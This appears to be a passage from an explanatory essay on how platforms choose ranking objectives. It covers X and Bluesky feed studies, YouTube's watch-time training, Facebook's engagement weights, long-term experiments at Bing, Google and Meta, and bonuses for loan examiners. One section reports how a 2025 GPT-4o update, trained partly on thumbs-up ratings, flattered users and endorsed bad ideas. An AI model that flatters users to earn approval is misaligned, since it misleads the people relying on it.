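One possible reason for the anger in ranked feeds is that people respond to posts they dislike. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this on X (formerly Twitter). In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the user's "For You" feed.

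They compared these estimates with each person's own values by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if they have opposite orders and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The posts available from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' values, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. The correlation was −0.15 for the posts the algorithm amplified. The table gives the results by party.

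| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm amplifies | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The algorithm amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. In a second study, the correlation for amplified posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch therefore seems modest but fairly reliable for Democrats, and doubtful for Republicans.

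Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could explain the mismatch. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but if every other action counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. A user who replies to posts to argue with them would then get more posts to argue with, and would reply to some of those too.

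However, the researchers didn't change anyone's feed, so they can't show that replies caused the mismatch. The evidence on what users did is also thin. The 149 people made 961 likes, reposts and replies, of which only roughly 65 were replies. Democrats' replies were also close to neutral rather than strongly opposed to their values. Democrats might also see more unwelcome posts simply because more posts on X express Republican values. To separate these explanations, X could lower the weight on replies for a random group of users and see whether their feeds came closer to their values.

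X has reportedly made a change of this sort, though not as a published experiment. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm once favoured replies but said it no longer does. He called the model that predicts replies the largest contributor to "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger. X then gave that model's prediction a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. His account supports the explanation more directly than the correlations do, but outsiders can't check it.

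The table shows that users were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with, and likes and reposts made up more than nine tenths of recorded engagement. Some summaries make claims that these data don't support. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the institute that partly funded the study, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

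### Feeds that researchers designed

Researchers who study X have to do so without seeing how its algorithm works. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so Brady and colleagues could write their own ranking algorithms for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the plan before the experiment began, which made it harder for the researchers to pick out favourable results afterwards.

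Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans used one of three feeds, which they got at random:

- The *engagement* feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Meta.
- The *chronological* feed showed the newest posts first.
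- The *diversified* feed demoted people who post very often and posts that were likely to be toxic, and favoured posts that were likely to start a constructive conversation.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so they can conclude that the ranking caused these differences. The study of values on X can't support a claim that strong.

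The diversified feed reduced toxic content and outrage relative to the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is evidence against the common view that platforms must trade enjoyment for civility. But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Commercial ranking usually raises engagement, so the researchers' version may have been weaker than the algorithms it was modelled on, and easier to beat on enjoyment. Bluesky's users also lean left, and their tastes may differ from those of people on larger platforms.

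A platform may lose engagement if it removes toxic posts. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a browser-extension experiment with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group. Hiding them reduced engagement, including time spent and the number of advertisements people saw.

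By contrast, Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile political posts further down Twitter feeds did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. The two results can both be right, because a demoted post, unlike a hidden one, remains available to anyone who scrolls far enough. People could also spend less time on a platform while liking and sharing as often as before.

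We can't tell from lower engagement whether users were worse off. In the model of moreish content from an earlier section, people can gain from a shorter session if they hadn't meant to spend the extra time. But viewing time would also fall if people left because they found the feed duller. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask participants, or see whether they chose to keep the filter once the payments stopped.

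*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets users set a slider for each of the 19 Schwartz values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the tool ranks posts by the sum of these ratings, weighted by the user's sliders. Platforms also rank by a weighted sum, but they set the weights themselves and apply them to predictions of how the user will respond to each post.

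In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants often recognised the feeds that the sliders produced. They did so 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% of the time when several were, and they still did better than chance when all 19 were active. This suggests that the sliders do roughly what users expect, although a feed that balances many values is hard to tell from another.

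The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with their order in the engagement feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. The lack of correlation shows that the sliders change a feed a great deal, but it only weakly supports that conclusion. A feed sorted by post length might also be uncorrelated with engagement, and few people would want one. A longer trial is needed to test whether people would still prefer their chosen feed after a month.

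### Does the ranking change anyone's politics?

Studies of whether ranked feeds have lasting effects on political views have produced results that seem to conflict. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

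Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find an effect. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The experiment switched the algorithm *on* for some of them, which the Meta study had not tried.

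The views of people whom the researchers moved to the ranked feed became more conservative. Of this group, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 41%, compared with 33%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

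Switching the algorithm off for people who had started on the ranked feed changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations. This group was three times as large, so the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size. The result agrees with Meta's study, which also switched the algorithm off.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. It raised the chance of seeing conservative posts by 20% and liberal posts by 3%. People who moved to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, their feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left it. Users who had been on the ranked feed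 for years had already chosen whom to follow under its influence, and they kept following the same accounts after the researchers switched it off.

If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, a chronological feed contains part of the algorithm's effect. Any comparison between the ranked and chronological feeds, including the one in the Twitter study, will then understate that effect.

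The explanation isn't certain, because people had chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, were more likely to have a college education, and had changed X's default setting. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for such recorded differences. But the researchers could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both someone's choice of feed and how they respond to a new one. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a random group, then off again for a random half of them, and check whether that half's views went back.

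The studies also measured different things, as the table shows.

| Platform and date | What changed | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, February 2023 | Ranked instead of chronological tweets | Feelings about opponents just after each tweet | Worse by 0.17 standard deviations |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | Attitudes and polarisation, up to three months later | No detectable effect |
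| X, summer 2023 | Algorithm off | Views on policy and current events after seven weeks | No significant effect |
| X, summer 2023 | Algorithm on | The same views | More conservative by 0.12 standard deviations |
| X, summer 2023 | Algorithm on or off | Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | No significant effect |
| Bluesky, late 2024 | Engagement instead of chronological feed | How hostile users thought their network was | More hostile |

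Views on a current court case can change in seven weeks, but party loyalty forms over many years, and switching the algorithm on or off on X did not affect it. A tweet can also briefly worsen someone's opinion of their opponents without changing it permanently. The results in the table therefore don't directly contradict each other. The only lasting change in people's own political views appears where researchers switched the algorithm on. That result comes from one platform in one summer, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences.

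Switching a whole algorithm on or off also changes entertainment, news and political attacks all at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them has an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that this may be why earlier experiments gave mixed results. The experiment used a language model to find posts that express partisan hostility and moved only those posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how people felt about the other party, which suggests that switching to a chronological feed can leave polarisation unchanged even though some of the posts in a ranked feed increase it.

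### Should people's answers replace their clicks?

Several of these studies treat what people say they want as the standard and find that engagement falls short of it. Economists have usually relied on what people do instead, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, and their stated preferences may not predict their behaviour. For example, someone may ask for foreign news and then skip every article about it.

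Ranking a feed by people's careful answers isn't necessarily fairer than ranking it by their quick reactions. In a study of Facebook by Agan and others, engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own results on politics, where ranking by stated preference removed posts from the other side. People may favour their own race without meaning to but avoid their political opponents on purpose. If so, ranking by stated preference will make a feed more politically one-sided.

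People's answers also depend on what they are asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants clearly distinguished content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed would put first. But they judged the feed as a whole and traded off qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance. A person may want one article in ten to challenge their views and still answer "no" when asked about each such article, so a system trained on answers about single articles would remove all of them. Some participants also thought about what other people ought to see, which can differ from what they wanted for themselves.

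Questions about general values are even less closely related to what someone wants to read. A person who values caring may not want a feed full of appeals from charities. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality". He suspected that many people want to see diverse views, but said that he had no data on this and that the preference might not correspond to any of the 19 values.

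These are good reasons not to rank by survey answers alone. They are weaker as a defence of ranking by engagement, because engagement includes several kinds of behaviour. On X, people's reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did. A platform that ranks by behaviour still has to decide how much a reply counts compared with a repost, and as an earlier section explained, it can't determine that from records of behaviour. Surveys could help to set the weights. If people who reply to a post usually say they don't want more like it, the platform has a reason to give replies less weight.

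Many platforms already do something like this on a small scale. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that companies have trained models to predict survey answers, and that ranking with these predictions can improve *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back. Most ranking still depends on engagement, partly because platforms record far more clicks than survey answers. Companies that earn their money from advertising also have little reason to adopt a feed that people like better but use less.

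Retention can't settle the dispute, because people who are unhappy with a feed may still return out of habit or because their friends are there. A more direct test would be to give a random group a feed ranked by predicted survey answers for several months, then ask them how satisfied they were, using questions that the ranking hadn't been trained on. None of the experiments described here did this. The Bluesky trial came closest, but its diversified feed followed the researchers' idea of a good conversation rather than each user's stated wishes.

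Platforms are well placed to run such a test, but the reasons they give for changing a feed need careful reading. *Ranking by engagement* observes that sensitive content causes companies trouble with advertisers, regulators, politicians and the press. Companies hesitate to act against this content openly, especially when it is political, so they often target it through proxies and prefer to justify the change by citing user preferences or retention. A company may therefore be right that its users wanted less of something, even if it changed the feed for another reason.

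## What platforms reported after changing their own objectives

In 2012, YouTube stopped recommending the videos that people were most likely to click on and began recommending those that would keep them watching. According to YouTube, views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change because it thought viewers would get more value from the new recommendations.

YouTube told video makers in a post about the change that ranking by views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if people then abandoned them. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also had commercial reasons, since more viewing meant more advertising revenue and the average household still watched several hours of television a day. The new aim was to lengthen viewers' overall sessions on YouTube. Some video makers had shortened their videos so that viewers would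 finish more of each one, and YouTube told them that this wouldn't help.

YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. This is good evidence that the engineers achieved their goal, but weaker evidence that viewers were happier, because videos that are hard to stop watching would also have raised viewing time.

### Turning clicks into minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the system that later ranked the videos. Its last stage is a classifier trained on whether people clicked, but altered to predict minutes watched. Training weights each clicked video by the minutes the person watched and gives each unclicked video a weight of one.

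We can work out what this model learns. Suppose YouTube shows a video $N$ times to people with identical records, $k$ of them click, and together they watch for $W$ minutes. If the model outputs $s$ for all of them, its total log loss is

$$-W\log s-(N-k)\log(1-s)$$

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means $W/s=(N-k)/(1-s)$. Rearranging gives the odds:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{W}{N-k}$$

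The odds are therefore the total minutes divided by the number of *unclicked* impressions. YouTube uses them to predict watch time, although the mean watch time is $W/N$, the minutes divided by *all* impressions. With $k$ clicks in $N$ impressions, the odds are too high by a factor of $1/(1-k/N)$, which is close to 1 if clicks are rare.

| Video, shown 100 times | Clicks | Minutes watched | Odds | Mean minutes per impression |
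|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely clicked | 5 | 20 | 20/95 = 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Sometimes clicked | 10 | 100 | 100/90 = 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Often clicked | 60 | 60 | 60/40 = 1.50 | 0.60 |

Ranking by odds puts the third video first, even though the second has more watch time. The error always favours videos that people click often, so a platform with high click rates would partly return to ranking by clicks. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* confirms this with a simulation in which the odds matched the mean watch time almost exactly at a click rate of 0.1%, but were twice as large at a click rate of 50% (12.6 against 6.3).

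A developer could remove the error by entering each clicked impression twice, once as a click weighted by its minutes and once as a non-click with a weight of one, which makes the denominator $N$.

The target also differs a little from the aim YouTube announced in 2012. This part of the training weights each video by the minutes spent watching it, so a video's weight doesn't increase if it leads someone to watch other videos.

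YouTube's method suits a page of thumbnails, most of which people ignore. In apps such as TikTok, every video plays automatically, so there are no clicks to learn from. *SWaT* (2024) calls the assumption of rare clicks inappropriate for such apps, and *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) also objects that the labels are missing or unreliable.

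*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) reports a test of the method on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The researchers counted a video as "clicked" if its watch time was in the top 40%. The method's average error was more than twice that of a model trained on watch time with squared error, but it ordered 69.4% of random pairs of videos correctly, compared with 68.4% for the other model. In a 24-hour test on more than 15 million users per group, it also produced 0.18% more viewing. Kuaishou needed only the order of the videos, so inflated predictions did little harm.

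A third model raised viewing further, to 0.75% above the squared-error model. It predicted how a video's watch time would compare with that of other videos of similar length, then converted that prediction back into time. The researchers wanted to stop long videos from having an unfair advantage, which they describe as a growing problem on many platforms. A one-day test is too short to show whether the extra viewing lasted.

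Another option is to replace the classifier with a regression whose loss is designed for amounts that are often zero. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes a service that switched from classification to Tweedie regression to increase viewing time and, through it, revenue. Both reportedly rose in an online test. Like squared error, the Tweedie loss is smallest when the model predicts the mean, so it avoids the bias that comes from taking logs.

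### What did watch time reward?

Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, quote a YouTube spokeswoman who said the 2012 change was meant to reduce deceptive clickbait. But critics inside and outside the company told them it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

Both accounts could be true. A video with a misleading thumbnail gets a click but only a few seconds of viewing, so it does worse when the objective is watch time than when it is views. A conspiracy film that holds someone for an hour does much better under watch time. Neither side offered an experiment that isolates the effect of the objective on what people uploaded or watched.

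YouTube came to think that some watch time was worth little. It gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. It therefore began surveying viewers, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Someone who gives three stars to an hour-long video and five stars to a ten-minute one has 70 minutes of watch time but only 10 minutes of valued watch time.

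Few people fill in YouTube's surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Staff keep some answers out of training and check the predictions against them. This check covers only people who responded, just as a lender's test on approved borrowers leaves out rejected applicants.

The system also predicts likes, dislikes and shares, and it gives them less weight for people whose shares are weak predictors of their ratings. Beaupré, a YouTube director, said in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that the objective is long-term user value. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. He described a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes, which raises watch time and probably lowers the survey score.

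Asking viewers doesn't remove every problem. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal fans tend to click "like" and give glowing survey answers. She found over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on the latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Dislikes can mislead too, as when crowds of viewers disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against the company's policies.

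YouTube accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and says it doesn't want to recommend such videos anyway. In 2019, it announced that it would recommend less harmful misinformation and less of what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators rate examples using public guidelines, and a model learns to copy their ratings. These ratings add a judgement about what is good for society to a system that had mostly been built to predict what viewers want.

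YouTube reports that in the United States, watch time from recommending borderline content to people who didn't subscribe to the channel fell by 70%. That figure depends on YouTube's own classifier, so it doesn't count harmful videos the classifier missed.

YouTube also says that an earlier decision to demote salacious, tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. That would be a large gain by the standards of Kuaishou, where a typical improvement to the algorithm adds about 0.1%. If the figure is right, promoting those videos had reduced watch time as well as goodwill, so the old ranking was not maximising watch time even though that was its objective.

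### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook was changing its news feed's objective to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but thought the time would be better spent.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation based on internal Facebook documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The documents included the points that Facebook used to measure its success. A like earned 1 point, a reaction such as "angry" or a share without added text earned 5, and a substantial comment or a share with text earned 30. Facebook adjusted the totals according to how closely the people were connected.

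With these weights, and leaving out the adjustment, a post with 100 likes earns 100 points, while a post with 20 likes and 4 long comments earns 140. The long comments earn the same points whether they are friendly or insulting.

According to the Journal, Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among shared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacks on opponents. One party in Poland estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output. Parties may have had other reasons to become more negative, but they admitted to the behaviour themselves and blamed the ranking for it.

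The company's stated motive may not have been its only one. The documents also show that comments and other interactions had been declining during 2017, and that some staff saw the new objective as a way to reverse the decline.

Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that any ranking system can be exploited, which is why it employs people to find and limit the abuse. Zuckerberg pointed out that the company made the change knowing people would spend less time on the site. This reasonably answers the charge that Facebook only ever maximised viewing, but it doesn't address whether 30 points was too many for a comment.

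Facebook later changed some of the weights. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the company had cut the weight of an "angry" reaction in stages, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. According to internal documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

### Results that changed with time

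A short experiment can favour a change that does damage later. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the poor results led people to click on more advertisements.

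Bing's executives had set share of searches and revenue per search as two of their main goals, so by those measures the bug was a triumph. Kohavi and colleagues split the number of monthly searches into three parts:

$$\text{searches}=\text{users}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}}$$

An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't show whether a change would attract more people. The number of searches per session should fall if people find answers faster, but it also falls if they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people come back.

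Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 searches in each. A bug that raises searches per session to 2.2 increases total searches from 20 to 22. If the user then tires of Bing and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6.

Kohavi and colleagues argued that such a fall would happen but didn't measure it. They reasoned as one might about a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. The argument is convincing, but the Bing case is direct evidence only that the short-run measures were misleading. Bing now weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu.

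Google did measure the later effect. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them (*ads blindness*). Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't answer this well, because the immediate effect of showing more advertisements is large and varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system, which can hide a slow change in people's habits.

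They found two ways to separate habits from the immediate effect. The following figures are invented.

| What users had seen for three months | What they see today | Clicks on ads per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Normal number of ads | Normal | 100 |
| Normal number of ads | More ads | 120 |
| More ads | More ads | 90 |
| More ads | Normal | 75 |

On the first day, extra advertisements raise clicks from 100 to 120. Three months later, the same users click 90 times, 10 fewer than before the change.

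The first method is a *post-period*. After three months, Google shows everyone the normal number of advertisements and compares the two groups, which gives 75 against 100 in this example. Both groups now see the same thing, so the difference must come from what they saw before. But this method gives no results until the experiment is over.

The second method gives results during the experiment. Each day, Google picks a new set of users who usually see the normal number and shows them more for that day only. It compares them with the users who have seen more all along. Here the figure is 120 for the new set and 90 for the long-exposed users. Both methods show that the long exposure reduced clicking by a quarter.

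Google's experiments tracked browser cookies, small files that identify a returning browser and that people can delete. The cookies that survived for months might have been unusual, but Hohnhold and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, because ad quality predicted how people's behaviour would change and there is no obvious reason it would predict a bias in the cookies. But the experiments couldn't capture how advertisers would respond.

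In 2011, Google changed the formula that ranks advertisements to account for these long-run effects. It later cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, summarises the finding as less money at first but more in the end. Google had an interest in showing more advertisements if that earned more money, so its decision to show fewer is some evidence that it believed the result.

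Facebook found a similar reversal with notifications. In a 2022 post, Meta's analytics staff described a test that sent some users far fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, but the analysts kept the same users in the test, and the loss gradually shrank and then became a gain. A company that stopped the test early would have gone back to sending more notifications.

The design is simpler than Google's because it compares the same two groups throughout the test. It measures the total effect on visits but does not identify why that effect changed. People may have started to trust the few remaining notifications, or formed a habit of opening the app unprompted.

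Kohavi and colleagues warn that an experiment's results often seem to trend up or down in the first few days by chance alone, so a recovery is weak evidence unless it is large and lasting. They also found that running a test for longer didn't make the estimate more precise for several of Bing's key measures.

Sending fewer notifications can raise the click rate even if people click on fewer of them in total. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that demotes repetitive notifications, and reports that people now get fewer each day and click on a larger share. Suppose someone clicks on 3 out of 10 notifications, and the new system drops 5 of the 10, including one that the person would have clicked. The click rate rises from 30% to 40%, but the number of clicks falls from 3 to 2.

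### An outside test of Facebook's advertisements

Researchers can sometimes run long tests without a platform's help. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most advertisements for one group. For another, it replaced each advertisement with one Facebook had chosen for somebody else, so users saw the same number of advertisements but ones less well matched to them. Each group had its own control group.

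Hiding 82% of the advertisements raised time on Facebook by about 6%, but this increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the main analysis. Analyses that limited the influence of extreme users showed a clearer but still small increase. The effect stayed about the same over 19 weeks. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment on Facebook with a similar result, which suggests that cutting advertisements by 10% would increase time spent by about 1%.

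After six weeks, replacing the advertisements had not significantly changed how much people used Facebook. Over the full 19 weeks, it reduced their time on the site by 13%, or 1.7 minutes a day. Since that average includes the first six weeks, the fall in the later weeks was probably larger. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people gradually revised their opinion of Facebook as they saw more irrelevant advertisements.

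Unlike in the notifications test, the effect never changed sign. It was absent at first and later negative, so a six-week test would still have missed the main result. The researchers had preregistered only the six-week period for their main analysis, and by the end a large minority of participants had dropped out, though at similar rates in every group. The extension also worked only on computers, while many people use Facebook mainly on their phones.

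The researchers also asked people how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks. Neither change affected the answer. But the researchers asked at six weeks, before the decline in use was visible, so the answers can't show whether people later valued Facebook less.

The results don't contradict Google's, because Google counted clicks on advertisements and the Facebook experiment mainly concerned time on the site. People can learn to ignore advertisements without leaving, in which case time spent would hardly change while the value of each advertisement fell.

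### A chatbot that learned to flatter

Training chatbots on users' reactions can cause the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It said that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and that the new rewards had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

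We can see how this works with an invented example. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the original reward and has a thumbs-up score of 0.5, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has weight $w$, training favours flattery when

$$0.7+0.9w>0.8+0.5w$$

which is true for any $w$ above 0.25. The original reward still prefers the honest reply, but it no longer decides the outcome.

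The tests before release had looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as expected, since the trial and the new reward both relied on immediate reactions. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. None of the tests that could block a release checked for flattery.

OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had seemed helpful, may have done harm in combination. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI was best placed to know what went wrong, so its account supports the claim that the reward contributed to the flattery, but it doesn't establish how much came from that reward alone.

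### What companies leave out

OpenAI's account and YouTube's account of losing a fifth of its views are easier to believe than most because they embarrassed the companies. Reports of success are harder to trust because companies have little reason to publish the changes that failed. Google's account is stronger than a bare claim of success because it sets out a method that other companies can use on their own data.

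Lawsuits can reveal some of what companies chose not to publish. In a court filing made public in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta and other platforms alleged that Meta had stopped a research project after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta replied that it had stopped the project because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were quoting selectively. The quotations in the filing may be accurate, but the plaintiffs chose them to support their case, and no court had ruled on what they meant when the filing became public.

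A judge's finding carries more weight, because both sides have had the chance to contest it. In the same month, federal judge James Boasberg ruled against the US government in a case accusing Meta of holding an illegal monopoly. He found that Americans look at posts from friends for only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Meta had an interest in that finding, since it helped show that the company competes with TikTok and YouTube.

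The figure is also hard to reconcile with Facebook's 2018 announcement that it would put friends and family first. It doesn't prove that the change of objective failed, because TikTok's success gave Meta a strong reason to show people more videos from strangers. It also doesn't measure how much time people would have spent on friends' posts if Facebook had kept its earlier ranking.

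## Evidence from lending on short-run default and long-run profit

Lenders can usually measure long-run results, because their records show how much each customer eventually paid, whereas platforms often have to guess what a jump in clicks will mean a year later. Economists have used lenders' records to study what happens when a lender judges its staff by a short-run measure, such as defaults in the first few months. They have also run experiments to test whether loans help borrowers.

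### Examiners paid to avoid early defaults

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British company that makes small, high-interest loans. The average first loan was £290 for five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of 663%, and 35% of first loans ended in default. The company earned most of its money from customers who kept borrowing. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top up their loan to the original amount, and 44% of first loans led to a top-up.

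Loan examiners in the company's 24 branches decided which first-time applicants to approve. They earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The bonus didn't depend on later profit because examiner turnover was 62% over six months, and many would have left before anyone knew how profitable their customers were.

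Whether a customer repaid the first loan predicted long-run profit poorly. It explained only about 25% of the variation, while the number of loans the customer took explained 41%.

A bonus like this can disadvantage a group even if no examiner is prejudiced. Suppose an examiner sees only a share $\beta$ of a customer's long-run value in the first few months, and approves an applicant when that visible part is at least $t$. The examiner then approves only if

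$$\text{long-run profit}\ge\frac{t}{\beta}$$

If $t$ is £160 and $\beta$ is 0.8 for native-born applicants, they need to be worth £200 to be approved. If $\beta$ is 0.4 for immigrants, perhaps because irregular incomes make them more likely to miss an early payment, they need to be worth £400. The examiner would refuse an immigrant worth £300 and approve a native-born applicant worth £250.

### Finding the borrowers at the margin

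To test whether immigrants faced a higher bar for approval, we need to compare the profits from applicants in each group who were only just approved. Average profits can't show this, because a group with many excellent customers will have a high average wherever the bar is set.

The company's way of assigning applicants solved the problem. A blind rotation assigned each first-time applicant to one of the examiners on duty, except that immigrants saw only examiners from their own background. Strict and lenient examiners therefore saw similar applicants, and the lenient ones lent to some whom the strict ones would have refused.

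In this invented example, each examiner sees 100 applicants from each group. The strict examiner lends to 60 of them and the lenient one to 70.

| | Profit, strict examiner | Profit, lenient examiner | Average profit per loan | Profit per extra loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born applicants | £16,000 | £18,000 | £262 | £200 |
| Immigrant applicants | £14,000 | £21,700 | £275 | £770 |

The lenient examiner's ten extra loans to immigrants bring in £7,700, or £770 each. The average loan to an immigrant is only £13 more profitable than the average loan to a native-born applicant, but at the margin the difference is £570. The general formula is

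$$\text{profit per extra loan}=\frac{\text{difference in profit per applicant}}{\text{difference in the share who get loans}}$$

which for immigrants is £77 divided by 0.10. Economists call this an *instrumental variables* estimate. The examiner is the instrument, because who sees an applicant changes their chance of a loan but is otherwise unrelated to how profitable they are.

Dobbie and colleagues applied this idea to 45,507 applicants and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. For each applicant, they measured the examiner's leniency from the examiner's other applicants, so that the applicant's own outcome couldn't affect the measure. Moving from the strictest examiner to the most lenient raised the share of applicants who took a loan by 36 percentage points.

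The estimate is correct only if the examiner affects profit solely through the decision to lend. That is plausible here, since examiners met each applicant once and couldn't change the size, price or length of the loan. A lenient examiner must also approve anyone whom a strict one would approve. This second assumption would fail if, say, some strict examiners approved parents whom lenient examiners would reject. Examiners who were lenient towards one kind of applicant tended to be lenient towards others, which supports the assumption without proving it.

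The table shows the results for borrowers at the margin. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

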